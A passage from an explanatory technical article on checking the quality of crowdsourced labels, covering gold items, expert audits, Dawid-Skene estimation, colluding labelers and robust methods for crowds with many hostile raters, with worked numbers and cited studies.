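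Microsoft researchers worked on the same problem. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013), in *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale*, proposed producing gold automatically from workers' own answers, and Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, set out the method in more detail. The buyer starts with a small gold set made by experts. The system then sends each candidate item to one worker after another, choosing whoever has the highest score on

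share of past answers that matched the gold answer + 1/√(number of past answers)

The second term gives less-tested workers a chance to prove themselves. Someone who has matched 16 of 20 gold answers scores 1.02, just ahead of someone who has matched 90 of 100. As a worker's record grows, the bonus shrinks and accuracy counts for more.

The system stops collecting answers once the leading answer is far enough ahead, and that answer becomes the gold answer. After t answers, the lead has to be at least C√t − εt, where C and ε are settings that balance cost against accuracy. The first term allows for the lead that could arise by chance, which grows with √t. With C = 2 and ε = 0.1, for example, the system stops after four answers if they all match. If it reaches 16 answers, it stops there only if at least 12 of them agree.

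Abraham and colleagues simulated 1,000 workers whose accuracy followed the pattern they had found in more than 1,500 real workers. Their method produced 5,000 gold items with 35 to 50 percent fewer answers than sending items to workers at random, at the same error rate. But the simulation assumed that all items were equally hard. In the researchers' own records from a Microsoft labeling platform, with 250,000 answers to 2,700 tasks, difficulty was spread almost evenly over a wide range.

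Gold items made this way look like ordinary items because they once were. However, the method treats the most common answer as the correct one. The researchers warn of "self-fulfilling loops", in which workers with high scores share a mistake, the system records it as the right answer, and their scores rise further. If hostile labelers earned high scores first, they would help determine the answers used to score everyone else.

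### Checking after the labels are in

Workers can't recognise the items in an expert audit, because the company picks them after the workers have labeled them, but an audit takes far more expert time than gold. Auditing 13 items from each of the 200 workers would take 2,600 expert judgments. Gold items could provide the same number of checks with 100 expert judgments if the company reused 100 items, or about 870 if each item appeared only three times, though the company would also have to pay for 2,600 extra labels.

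If an expert judgment costs ten times as much as an ordinary label, an audit check costs as much as 10 labels. A gold answer costs as much as 1.1 labels if each item is used 100 times, and 4.3 if each is used three times. Tests must be longer when labelers recognise gold items, but gold is still the cheaper way to find guessers until they recognise about 70 percent of the items used 100 times, or 36 percent of those used three times. Audits make more sense against hostile labelers, who have a stronger reason to learn the gold items and may recognise nearly all of them.

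Judging a whole batch takes far fewer checks than judging each person. By the earlier formula, about 133 randomly chosen checks are enough to distinguish a batch with 10 percent wrong labels from one with 20 percent, with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues write in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) that people running labeling projects usually choose the number of checks without any statistical justification and often check too few labels. If the company's audit of 200 labels found an error rate of about 10 percent, the margin of error would be roughly 4 percentage points either way. Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a factory inspection method that decides whether a batch is good enough without estimating its exact error rate. They show that it can cut the number of checks by up to half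 with the same statistical guarantees.

The company can combine the two methods by reusing audited items as gold items. After an audit, it has expert answers to 200 randomly chosen ordinary items, and it can use the ones with clear answers to test labelers who haven't seen them. Six weekly audits of that size would supply up to 1,200 new gold items, with no expert work beyond the audits. These items would look like the rest of the data, though labelers could come to recognise them if they saw them too often.

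An audit comes too late to prevent bad labels. To keep them out of training, the company has to hold each batch until the experts have finished checking it.

### Gold items that labelers are meant to notice

Some buyers use gold items to teach labelers, telling them right after each one how well they did. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested this visible gold on a job in which people drew a box around every face in 140 photographs, each containing 1 to 14 faces. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, and gave a missed face a score of zero.

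| Version of the job | Average score |
|---|---|
| No visible gold | 73.7 |
| Pay based on the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Bonus afterwards for each correctly marked face | 59.5 |
| Visible gold in one task out of five | 75.5 |
| Visible gold mostly near the start | 75.7 |
| The same, with a running score, bonuses and dismissals | 79.3 |

Hettiachchi and colleagues report the rise from 73.7 to 79.3 as a gain of 7 percent. Feedback and a warning about poor work produced only about two points of that rise. The rest came when the researchers also displayed each worker's current score, paid bonuses for good results, gave another gold item after a bad answer, and blocked workers who failed three gold items in a row and had a low average. Blocking removes poor workers as well as encouraging the others, so the experiment can't show how much anyone learned.

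The version with most of the gold near the start put gold items at tasks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, then one in every 20 after the fiftieth task. Over 100 tasks, 11 percent were gold instead of 20 percent, with no loss of quality. When all the gold items came at the beginning, workers' accuracy declined as they went on.

Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Gadiraju's team on four kinds of task, in which training with gold items improved performance by 5 percent and cut the time taken by 40 percent. Workers who learn which items were gold can also point out mistakes in the answer key.

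This doesn't make visible gold a good defence against hostile labelers. The Amazon workers came from a pool of more than 8,000 people who had already qualified for this kind of work, which excluded deliberate spammers. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that workers can easily mark visible gold items, so others may know them in advance.

Its teaching effect may also be narrow. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, only a tenth of which contained one. People tend to miss targets this rare. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, each with a T that the researchers pointed out afterwards. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and how much better they got at finding each letter depended on how often it appeared in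 the extra displays. Further tests suggested that the extra displays helped mainly by making the target seem more common, which drew attention to shapes like it, and not through feedback alone.

By the same reasoning, labelers who keep meeting planted dosage errors might get better at finding wrong doses but no better at noticing that a warning is missing. If the company then tested them with more dosage errors, their scores would overstate their accuracy on other kinds of mistake. A company that wants to both train and test labelers needs a separate gold set for each, and the hidden test set should include mistakes that the training didn't cover.

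## Can labelers be checked against one another instead?

Gold items and audits both need answers from someone the buyer trusts. But if several labelers judge the same ordinary item, the buyer can learn about each labeler from how often they agree with the others. If the company with 100 labelers bought three labels per pair, its 9,000 ordinary labels would cover 3,000 pairs.

The simplest score is the share of a labeler's answers that match the majority, but the majority may include careless people. Latent-truth estimation tries to correct for this by inferring the true answers and each labeler's reliability together. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They developed it for patient records, where clinicians make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. *Balancing Quality and Variation*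 (2025) calls their model foundational to many later ones.

### One round with three labelers

The method works in a loop:

1. Guess each item's answer by majority vote.
2. Score each labeler against the guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to labelers with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the simplest version for two choices, A and B, each labeler i has a single accuracy, p_i. Let T_k be the current probability that A is the right answer to item k. Step 2 sets

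p_i = (sum of T_k where i chose A + sum of (1 − T_k) where i chose B) / (number of items i labeled)

If A and B are equally common, step 3 sets

T_k / (1 − T_k) = product of p_i/(1 − p_i) for labelers who chose A × product of (1 − p_i)/p_i for labelers who chose B

*Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) derives this second formula from Bayes' rule. Here is one round with three labelers and five items.

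| Item | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Labeler 3 | Majority | Answer after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A (80%) |
| 2 | B | B | A | B | B (80%) |
| 3 | A | B | A | A | A (80%) |
| 4 | B | A | B | B | B (80%) |
| 5 | B | A | A | A | B (64%) |

Labeler 1 matches the majority on four of the five items, so p₁ is 0.8 and this labeler's vote multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Labelers 2 and 3 each match it on three items, so each of their votes multiplies the odds by only 1.5. On item 5, the odds in favour of A are 1.5 × 1.5 / 4 = 0.56, so the answer changes to B. On the other four items, labelers 2 and 3 disagree and their votes cancel out.

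In the next round, labeler 1's score is 77 percent and the others' scores fall to 47 percent. If the loop continues, labeler 1's score slowly approaches 100 percent and the others' approach 40 percent. These estimates are far too confident, since five items can't show that anybody is perfect. *Protecting the Dawid-Skene Algorithm against Low-Competence Raters and Collusion Attacks* (Kühne and Böhm, 2015) adds a small constant to the counts so that no probability reaches 0 or 1. The method also needs many more than five items. In the paper's simulation of 50 people who each rated 40 percent of the items, the estimates stabilized at about 400 items.

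Dawid and Skene's full method gives each labeler two accuracies, a_i for items whose answer is A and b_i for items whose answer is B. It also estimates π, the share of items whose answer is A, as the average of T_k. The formulas become

a_i = (sum of T_k where i chose A) / (sum of T_k over all items i labeled)

b_i = (sum of (1 − T_k) where i chose B) / (sum of (1 − T_k) over all items i labeled)

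T_k / (1 − T_k) = π/(1 − π) × product of a_i/(1 − b_i) for labelers who chose A × product of (1 − a_i)/b_i for labelers who chose B

### Independent errors and better-than-chance labelers

According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021), the method assumes that each labeler behaves the same way throughout, that labelers make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed, and that honest labelers do better than chance.

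Independence matters because the method multiplies the evidence from each vote. If five labelers with 75 percent accuracy all choose A, the method gives odds of 3⁵ = 243 to 1 that A is correct, a probability of 99.6 percent. But if all five just pick the longer reply, they are right or wrong together, and the true probability is still 75 percent.

The labels alone can't show whether the labelers are better than chance, because swapping every true answer and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p would leave the recorded labels exactly as probable. The method starts from the majority vote, so it in effect assumes that the majority is usually right.

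When that is false, the loop makes the guesses worse. In Kühne and Böhm's simulations, the method beat majority voting when the labelers' average accuracy was above 50 percent and did worse when it was below. With a poor crowd, the initial guesses are mostly wrong, so the worst labelers get the highest scores and more influence over the next guesses. Such crowds seem rare, but Kühne and Böhm cite a study of eight two-choice jobs in which average accuracy was 56 percent, and only 35 percent in one job.

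When a preference label has no true answer, the method treats the most popular taste as the truth. A careful labeler who usually disagrees with that taste gets a score below 50 percent, so the formula counts that person's votes in reverse.

### How much gold adds

Agreement with another labeler is weaker evidence than agreement with a gold answer, because the other labeler may be wrong. If the two labelers err independently, the earlier formulas for agreement with an expert and for test length give how many comparisons are needed to tell a labeler with 90 percent accuracy from a guesser, with a 5 percent chance of mistaking either for the other.

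| What the buyer compares each answer with | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| A gold answer | 11 |
| Another label that is right 90% of the time | 21 |
| Another label that is right 75% of the time | 62 |
| Another label that is right 60% of the time | 417 |

If a labeler gives 90 ordinary answers and another labeler has also answered each of those items, there are enough comparisons to check the first labeler when the others are right 75 percent of the time, but not when they are right only 60 percent. Gold items are therefore most useful when each labeler does few tasks or when labelers are often wrong.

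In *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017), Zheng, Li and colleagues tested 17 methods on five sets of real labels, four of which had a fixed list of choices. They also tried starting the loop with each labeler's score on 20 gold items instead of a majority vote.

| Task | Labels per item | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of Dawid–Skene | Change in Dawid–Skene with the gold test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
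| Do two listings show the same product? | 3 | 89.7% | 93.7% | +0.3 points |
| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.3% | 96.0% | −0.1 points |
| How relevant is a document? (4 choices) | 4.9 | 54.2% | 61.3% | +0.1 points |
| How adult is a website? (4 choices) | 8.4 | 36% | 36% | about +1 point |

Reweighting the votes improved accuracy much more than the gold test did on three of the four tasks. The largest gain from gold was on the relevance task, where a method that assigns each labeler a single accuracy rose from 48 to 55 percent correct. Dawid–Skene did better than that without gold. On the fifth task, scoring the emotion in a text from −100 to 100, a plain average beat every method that estimated labelers' reliability.

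These small gains don't show that gold tests are useless. Zheng and colleagues used the test only to set the starting scores, which the loop then recalculated, and they didn't dismiss anyone who did badly. Only the tweet labelers took a real test. For the other tasks, the researchers simulated one by drawing 20 answers at random from each person's work.

In another experiment, nine of the methods received the true answers to a random 0 to 50 percent of the items, with 100 repetitions for each share. The methods kept these answers fixed and used them along with the guesses to score labelers. Accuracy on the remaining items generally rose with the share of known answers, but only a few methods were sensitive to that share. Accuracy hardly changed for the tweets, where 20 labels per item were already enough to identify the good labelers. For the product task, even a 10 percent share means about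 830 distinct gold items, which would be a lot of expert work for a modest gain.

Kühne and Böhm's simulations, in which 2 to 15 percent of the items were gold, help explain these results. When average accuracy was above about 55 percent, gold barely improved the answers to the other items, because the method was already accurate. Below that, gold could help a great deal.

Overall accuracy can also hide errors on rare answers. In the product task, only about one pair in eight showed the same product, so answering "different" every time would be about 88 percent accurate. Zheng and colleagues therefore also used the F1 score, which combines the share of claimed matches that are real with the share of real matches found. Majority voting had an F1 score of 59 percent and Dawid–Skene 72 percent. The gold test raised F1 by 0.8 points for Dawid–Skene and by up to 2 points for other methods, more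 than it raised their accuracy.

Dawid–Skene did well here because it gives each labeler two accuracies, one for matching pairs and one for different pairs. A labeler needs to spot only one difference to answer "different" correctly, but has to check every feature to confirm a match. Suppose labelers are right on 95 percent of the different pairs and 60 percent of the matching ones. If two of three say "same", the two-accuracy formula gives a 90 percent probability of a match. A formula that used only their overall accuracy of 91 percent would give 58 percent.

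Measuring both accuracies with gold items requires a balanced gold set. If one item in eight is a match and each labeler gets 10 random gold items, about a quarter of labelers will see no matches.

A buyer could also spend the money on more labels for questions whose answers are still in doubt. Burke and Klein simulated a system that kept asking labelers about a question until the formula gave at least 90 percent confidence, and turned to an expert if confidence never got that high. Majority voting averaged 71 percent accuracy and used about 21 labels per question. The versions with a confidence threshold reached about 81 to 88 percent at a lower average cost, even though an expert cost five times as much as an ordinary labeler. Some of that gain came from the experts rather than from better use of the crowd's labels.

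### How a group that agrees can take over

Suppose seven people label every pair of replies. Four are honest, make independent mistakes and are each right 70 percent of the time. The other three have agreed to always choose the longer reply, which is better only half the time.

When the longer reply is worse, the three false votes win unless all four honest labelers are right, which happens only 24 percent of the time. When the longer reply is better, the same three labelers are right and almost always in the majority. Scores based on agreement with the majority are therefore badly wrong.

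| | True accuracy | Score after the first round | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest labeler | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| Each member of the group | 50% | 88% | 100% |

After the first round, the group's three votes outweigh all four honest ones, so the method always chooses the longer reply. The honest labelers agree with that choice half the time, and their votes end up with no weight. The majority vote was right on 62 percent of the pairs, but the final answers are right on only 50 percent.

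Random assignment makes collusion harder. If 5 of the company's 100 labelers work together and each pair goes to three random people, the group has a majority on only 0.6 percent of the pairs. With 20 colluding labelers, the share rises to 10 percent. But labelers who share a habit, or who paste their tasks into the same chatbot, can agree on wrong answers without planning to.

A hostile group can do more damage if it often answers truthfully. Traganitis and Giannakis simulated 60 labelers and 5,000 items with three possible answers, where each labeler answered about a fifth of the items. The hostile labelers gave the true answer on half of the items and the same false answer on the other half. As their number grew, Dawid–Skene's accuracy fell quickly to 50 percent, while majority voting declined more slowly until half the labelers were hostile. The truthful answers had presumably earned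 the group high scores, which gave its false answers more weight. When the hostile labelers made ordinary mistakes on the items they were trying to answer truthfully, Dawid–Skene stayed accurate until they were about 20 percent of the crowd.

Traganitis and Giannakis then separated the labelers into two groups by their patterns of agreement. The patterns didn't show which group was honest, so the researchers also needed either an honest majority or one labeler they already trusted.

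### Choosing which items to make gold

Kühne and Böhm choose gold items after the labels are in, and have trusted experts answer them. As with an audit, labelers can't recognise these items while they work. But Kühne and Böhm choose the items based on how strongly the labelers agreed on each one, not at random.

Suppose every labeler has accuracy c, errors are independent, and the winning answer is ahead by d votes. With two equally common answers, the odds that the winning answer is wrong are

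((1 − c)/c)^d

If five labelers are each right 60 percent of the time, a unanimous answer is wrong 12 percent of the time and a 3–2 majority is wrong 40 percent of the time, so the close votes are most worth checking. If each labeler is right only 40 percent of the time, a unanimous answer is wrong 88 percent of the time and a 3–2 majority 60 percent, so the unanimous answers are most worth checking.

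In the simulations with poor crowds, checking the items with the strongest agreement worked best, sometimes by a wide margin. It was most effective when agreement took account of the labelers' estimated reliability. Kühne and Böhm found that in a typical online community, where most people rate few items, a gold set of 2 percent (40 of the 2,000 items in their simulation) could offset many spammers and biased raters, though more uniform crowds needed a larger gold set.

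They also tested a rule for deciding how many gold items to use. It adds one item at a time, reruns the whole method, and stops when the latest additions no longer change any answers. When a gold item cost as much as one more correct answer was worth, the rule achieved over 90 percent of the maximum net benefit. Progress can be uneven, though. In one run, the first 62 gold items changed little, and the 63rd reversed almost every answer.

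Checking unanimous answers also helps against collusion, because colluding raters produce strong agreement. Kühne and Böhm simulated colluders who all gave the same rating to a chosen set of items, and measured how far the method overestimated their accuracy. With 50 raters and 30 percent of the items in the chosen set, the overestimate rose sharply once the colluders' share of the raters passed a threshold of about 20 to 40 percent, depending on how much work the honest raters did. The damage also spread to items the colluders hadn't touched, because the method misjudged honest raters who had disagreed with the colluders.

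In this crowd, making a random 5 percent of the items gold (20 of 400) removed almost all of the overestimate, and random choice worked slightly better than choosing items by agreement. In the larger crowd, which had few ratings per item, choosing by simple agreement worked better. It removed the overestimate with a gold set of just over 10 percent of items, however many raters colluded. Choosing the items with the closest votes barely helped there unless almost every item was gold.

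These colluders followed a fixed plan regardless of the checks. A group that knew the rule could have one member dissent on each item so that its false answers wouldn't look unanimous. Estimating the error rate of the whole batch also still requires a random sample, because items chosen for strong agreement don't represent the batch.

### Tolerating a hostile minority

*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) proposes a method that uses no gold and limits the influence of any small group of labelers. For two-choice labels, it defines a labeler's skill as s = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the labeler is right, so s is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. Let c_ij be the rate at which labelers i and j agree minus the rate at which they disagree. If their errors are independent, c_ij = s_i · s_j.

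With three better-than-chance labelers, this is enough to find everyone's skill. The first labeler's is

s₁ = √(c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃)

Suppose labelers 1 and 2 agree 74 percent of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66 percent, and 2 and 3 agree 62 percent. The three values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so s₁ is 0.8 and labeler 1 is 90 percent accurate.

A hostile labeler can distort any comparison they take part in, but not a comparison between two honest labelers. Each colleague j provides a separate estimate of labeler i's skill, c_ij/s_j. Ma and Olshevsky's method discards up to F of the highest estimates above the current value and up to F of the lowest below it, averages the rest, and repeats this for all labelers until the values settle. Suppose five honest colleagues give estimates of 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.83, and two hostile ones produce 0.1 and 3.0. The plain average is 1.02, an impossible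 value for a skill. With F = 2 and a current value of 0.80, the method keeps the middle three estimates and gets 0.80.

Suppose no labeler shares tasks with more than F hostile colleagues. Ma and Olshevsky proved that this method is then guaranteed to recover the honest labelers' skills if and only if the crowd is well enough connected. This means that for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group must include someone who shares tasks with 2F + 1 or more people outside it. Otherwise, a poorly connected group could be misled by the few outsiders it shares tasks with.

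If the buyer chooses at random which labelers share tasks, the hostile share that the method can tolerate is about

1 / (2 · ln(ln n))

where n is the number of labelers. This shrinks extremely slowly, and is still about 16 percent for 10 billion people. The proof concerns very large crowds, so 16 percent is only a rough guide for a company with 100 labelers. Ma and Olshevsky note that an earlier method can tolerate nearly half, but its guarantee requires most labelers to have answered most of the items.

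Both the proof and the formula assume that the buyer can measure agreement accurately, which takes many shared tasks. If the company gave each pair of replies to two labelers and each labeler worked with 10 colleagues, a labeler would share only about nine tasks with each colleague. An agreement rate measured on nine tasks is typically off by about 15 percentage points. Giving each labeler fewer colleagues would make the rates more precise, but a few hostile labelers could then do more harm.

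Ma and Olshevsky compared their method with 12 others on 17 sets of real labels, after replacing some of the labelers with simulated hostile ones. Their method had the lowest error on 16 sets, and the ordinary labelers in the remaining set seemed unreliable. On several large data sets, it was the only method that still worked when about half the labelers were hostile, well above the share covered by the proof. In their simulations, the most damaging attackers shared tasks with many other labelers, coordinated closely, and answered correctly some of the time, but less than half.

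On some of the original data sets, with no hostile labelers added, other methods were more accurate. Discarding extreme estimates also removes some evidence from honest labelers, so a buyer who faces no attack may get slightly worse labels by using this protection.

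## How much trusted checking is needed if most labelers are hostile?

When hostile labelers outnumber honest ones, a company can't recover the truth from the labels alone, however many it collects. Suppose 30 of the company's 100 labelers are honest and 70 are hostile, and everyone rates replies from 0 to 1. Thirty of the hostile labelers shuffle the honest ratings among the replies and all follow the same shuffled list, with the same small random errors that honest people make. Another 30 do the same with a different shuffle. The company now sees three groups of 30 whose members agree with one another equally well, and it can't tell from the ratings which group is honest.

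*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) uses this argument to show that a buyer needs to judge some items itself when fewer than half of the labelers are honest. If 51 of the 100 labelers were honest, the other 49 couldn't form an equally large group.

A few trusted answers can be enough to break the tie. Suppose the labels are two-way choices, and the three groups give three competing answer keys, two of which are wrong on half the items. Each random item that a trusted expert answers has an even chance of exposing each false key, so after eight answers the chance that either false key still fits is below 1 percent. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, point out that the number of trusted answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They named this approach semi-verified learning, in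 which the buyer uses a small data set that it can trust to interpret a large one that it can't.

Eight trusted answers are enough only if each false key is wrong on a large share of the items. For the same confidence, the company needs 51 if each false key is wrong on 10 percent of the items, and 528 if each is wrong on 1 percent. The company also has to find the competing keys first, which is hard when each labeler has judged only a small part of the data.

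### Finding the groups that agree

Steinhardt and colleagues consider a buyer who wants to pick the best items in a large collection, such as the best half. A fraction α of the raters are reliable. The rest may behave in any way, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Each rater gets a random selection of items. The buyer also rates a few random items itself, as in an expert audit, but only after the raters have finished, so hostile raters can't adjust their answers to the checks.

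Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are good, so they form one large group with similar opinions. There can be at most 1/α non-overlapping groups that each contain at least a fraction α of the raters. With α = 0.3 there are at most three, so the buyer can compare each group's ratings with the buyer's own and keep the group that matches best.

Finding the groups by comparing raters two at a time rarely works. If there are 100,000 items and each rater sees 100, two raters have on average a tenth of an item in common. The method therefore looks for patterns across the whole data set:

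1. It sets up a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, and predicts which items each rater would put in the top share if they rated everything.
2. It chooses the predictions that best fit the actual ratings, subject to a limit on how varied the rows can be. Raters who agree can share nearly the same row, which uses up little of the limit.
3. It scores every row against the buyer's own ratings and keeps the best-scoring fraction α of the rows.
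4. It averages those rows and uses the result to select the items.

The limit in step 2 must allow about 1/α groups, since hostile raters could produce that many shuffled copies of the honest opinions. Steinhardt and colleagues also cap the number of items that each row can select. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to only a tenth. Hostile raters may supply some of the rows kept in step 3, but those rows do little harm because they agree with the buyer.

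### The number of trusted ratings

Let β be the share of items the buyer wants to select and ε the loss of average quality it will accept, with quality measured from 0 to 1. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that the method succeeds with 99 percent probability if the buyer rates about

ln(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

items and, when there are as many raters as items, each rater rates about

1 / (βα³ε⁴)

Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how the numbers grow and not exactly how large they are.

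The settings β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 would suit the company's comparisons. If the company shows each pair in random order, reply A is better in about half of the pairs, and the task is to select those pairs. A loss of 0.1 means 10 percent of the resulting labels are wrong.

| Reliable share (α) | Accepted loss (ε) | Trusted ratings | Ratings from each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 840 | 740,000 |
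| 0.3 | 0.2 | 175 | 46,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,060 | 20 million |

Neither number depends on the size of the data set, so the same 840 trusted ratings would be enough for a million comparisons or a billion. Both numbers also depend very little on how many raters are hostile, because α appears only inside the logarithm.

The ε² arises because the buyer must detect small differences in average quality. Only about a fraction β of the items the buyer rates fall within any candidate selection, and the typical error in their average rating is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. To reduce that error to ε, the buyer has to rate about 1/(βε²) items, or 200 in the example. The logarithm, here 4.2, accounts for the risk that one of many wrong candidates looks good by luck.

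Steinhardt and colleagues showed that when α is no larger than β, any method needs at least on the order of 1/(βε²) trusted ratings, so a better method could improve on theirs by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Why the bound gives no budget for raters

A person who rated one item a minute for 40 hours a week would need about six years to rate 740,000. The number each person must rate also rises when there are more items than raters, since every item needs a rating. The company's job has 90 items per rater, so each person would have to rate 67 million items, although the job has only 9,000. In general, the formula requires more ratings per person than there are items unless the crowd has at least 740,000 people.

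A company with 100 labelers can simply have an expert check 13 submitted answers from each person, which takes 1,300 trusted judgments. By the earlier test-length calculation, that is enough to tell labelers with 90 percent accuracy from guessers, and constant liars are even easier to spot. For 740,000 labelers, the same check would take 9.6 million judgments, compared with 840 by the method of Steinhardt and colleagues. Their method therefore helps most when the crowd is too large to check each person.

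Steinhardt and colleagues say that their number of ratings per rater is probably higher than necessary. By loose analogy with results on finding communities in networks, they suggest that about ln(1/α)/(min(α, β)·ε²) might be enough when there are as many raters as items, but they leave this as an open question. In the example, that would be 400 ratings per rater, or less than seven hours' work at one item a minute.

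The guarantee also requires reliable raters to make independent errors and to agree with the buyer, on average, when the buyer considers one item clearly better than another. They can be harsher or more lenient than the buyer. For raters who give the buyer's yes-or-no verdict only 60 percent of the time, the loss the guarantee allows is three times as large as for raters who match the verdict on average. Reducing the loss to the same level takes about 11 times as many trusted ratings and 81 times as many ratings from each rater. If the reliable raters all favour long replies, their errors aren't independent and the guarantee no longer applies.

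### Testing labelers on disputed items

Far fewer trusted answers are enough if the honest labelers never make mistakes. In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) assume that a fraction α of labelers are perfect and the rest can answer in any way. The buyer wants to train a classifier, a program that sorts new items into two classes, rather than get a correct label for every item in a fixed collection. They also assume that some rule of a known type sorts the items without error.

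A random sample of labelers label the same item. If α is 0.3, hostile labelers make up at most 70 percent of the crowd. When more than 70 percent of the crowd give the same answer, at least one of them must be a perfect labeler, so the answer is right. To allow for sampling error, the method accepts an answer only if more than 92.5 percent of the sample agree. Otherwise a trusted expert labels the item, and from then on the method uses only labelers who answer that item correctly.

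Suppose 60 of 100 labelers give one answer and 40 give the other. If the expert sides with the 40, the company drops the 60 and the perfect labelers' share rises from 30 to 75 percent. If the expert sides with the 60, the company drops the 40 and that share rises to 50 percent. Hostile labelers can avoid the test only by answering correctly, which does no harm.

Hostile labelers can slow the process by dissenting in small numbers, so each test removes only a few of them. But Awasthi and colleagues say that at most 2/α trusted answers are needed, where α is the fraction of labelers who are perfect. That is six or seven when α is 0.3, and they say one is enough when α is about 0.4. The detailed version of their algorithm guarantees slower progress because it allows for error in measuring the vote. Under its update rule, going from 30 to 75 percent perfect labelers can take 16 trusted answers.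 Each labeler has to answer only the test items and a few others.

Judging every training item this thoroughly would take many labels, so the method trains three classifiers in turn. The second concentrates on items that the first gets wrong, and the third on items where the first two disagree. If each has an error rate of 5 percent on the items it was trained for, their majority vote is wrong at most 0.7 percent of the time. The buyer can therefore train each one on a fairly small set of carefully checked labels. The total number of labels is a constant multiple, depending on α, of the number a single perfect labeler would have to supply.

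These trusted answers work as gold items. The model assumes that every labeler has a fixed answer to every item, which in effect means that nobody recognises the gold items. If hostile labelers did recognise them, the buyer would keep finding new disputes, and each new test would fail as soon as those labelers learned of it.

### Honest labelers who make mistakes

A single mistake on a test item permanently removes an honest labeler. If honest labelers were right 90 percent of the time, fewer than half would pass seven tests. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) extends the method to honest labelers who sometimes err. Each test must remove a larger proportion of the hostile labelers than of the honest ones, so that the honest share keeps rising.

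With α = 0.3, the first test is guaranteed to remove only about 4 percent of the crowd, so honest labelers must err less often than that. The proof requires an error rate below α/16, or 1.9 percent. If honest labelers err 1 percent of the time, the update rule implies that at most about 20 trusted answers are needed before honest labelers make up 70 percent of the crowd. Tolerating such small error rates requires few extra trusted answers, but the method still excludes most of the honest labelers described so far, who are right 75 or 90 percent of the time.

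The limit applies to every item, however misleading. Zeng and Shen mention a survey in which more than 60 percent of people wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. They use it to show that majorities can be wrong, but it also shows how strong their assumption is. If the company used that question as a test, it would dismiss most of its honest labelers for sharing a common misconception. An expert who picks disputed items should leave out trick questions, even though crowds are most likely to split on them.

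Zeng and Shen also have a version that replaces most of the labels with comparisons. Labelers say which of two items is more likely to belong to a class, such as which of two patients is more likely to need intensive care. The buyer sorts the items by these answers and then finds the point where the class changes. For a million sorted items, this requires having several labelers label each of roughly 20 items. The buyer tests labelers on disputed comparisons as well as disputed labels, so the number of trusted answers needed roughly doubles.

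### A few ratings each from a vast crowd

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) reduced the work per rater much further. Suppose each rater answers yes or no about just two items, and 30 percent of raters are always right. Of the four possible pairs of answers for any two items, the correct pair gets at least 30 percent of the votes, so at least one other pair must get less than 25 percent, and the buyer can rule it out. Doing this for every two items leaves only a few groups of possible answer keys, with nearly identical keys in each group. The buyer then uses its trusted answers to choose among the groups.

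If only 25 percent of the raters were honest, the others could make all four combinations equally common, and the data would contain no information. In general, if each rater judges r items and honest raters err with probability p, the method works when

α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r

and no method can work when α is at or below that value. With ten items each and no honest mistakes, one honest rater in 1,000 is enough. With α = 0.3 and honest raters who are right 90 percent of the time, three items each are enough, compared with 740,000 in the theorem of Steinhardt and colleagues.

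The obstacle is now the number of raters. The buyer needs several people to judge every possible set of r items, so the crowd has to be larger than the number of items raised to the power r. For the company's 9,000 comparisons and r = 3, that is more than 700 billion people. The number of trusted answers again doesn't depend on the size of the data set. To get 90 percent of the answers right with a 5 percent risk of failure, the buyer needs about 100 trusted answers in principle, ignoring constant factors, or about 1,900 with the algorithm that is fast enough to use in practice.

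| Method, with α = 0.3 | What honest labelers must be like | Trusted answers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Rank items roughly as the buyer does | 840 | 740,000 ratings per person |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Never wrong | 7 to 16 | Labelers may recognise the tests |
| Zeng and Shen | Wrong less than 1.9% of the time on every item | About 20 | Labelers may recognise the tests |
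| Meister and Valiant | Right 90% of the time | 100 to 1,900 | More than 700 billion raters for 9,000 items |

The trusted answers in the middle two rows are used to produce a classifier, while those in the other two are used to get answers about a fixed collection, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The small numbers are possible only if honest labelers are almost perfect and the buyer can choose to check the disputed items. Steinhardt and colleagues allow for much less accurate raters and for mistakes in the buyer's own ratings.

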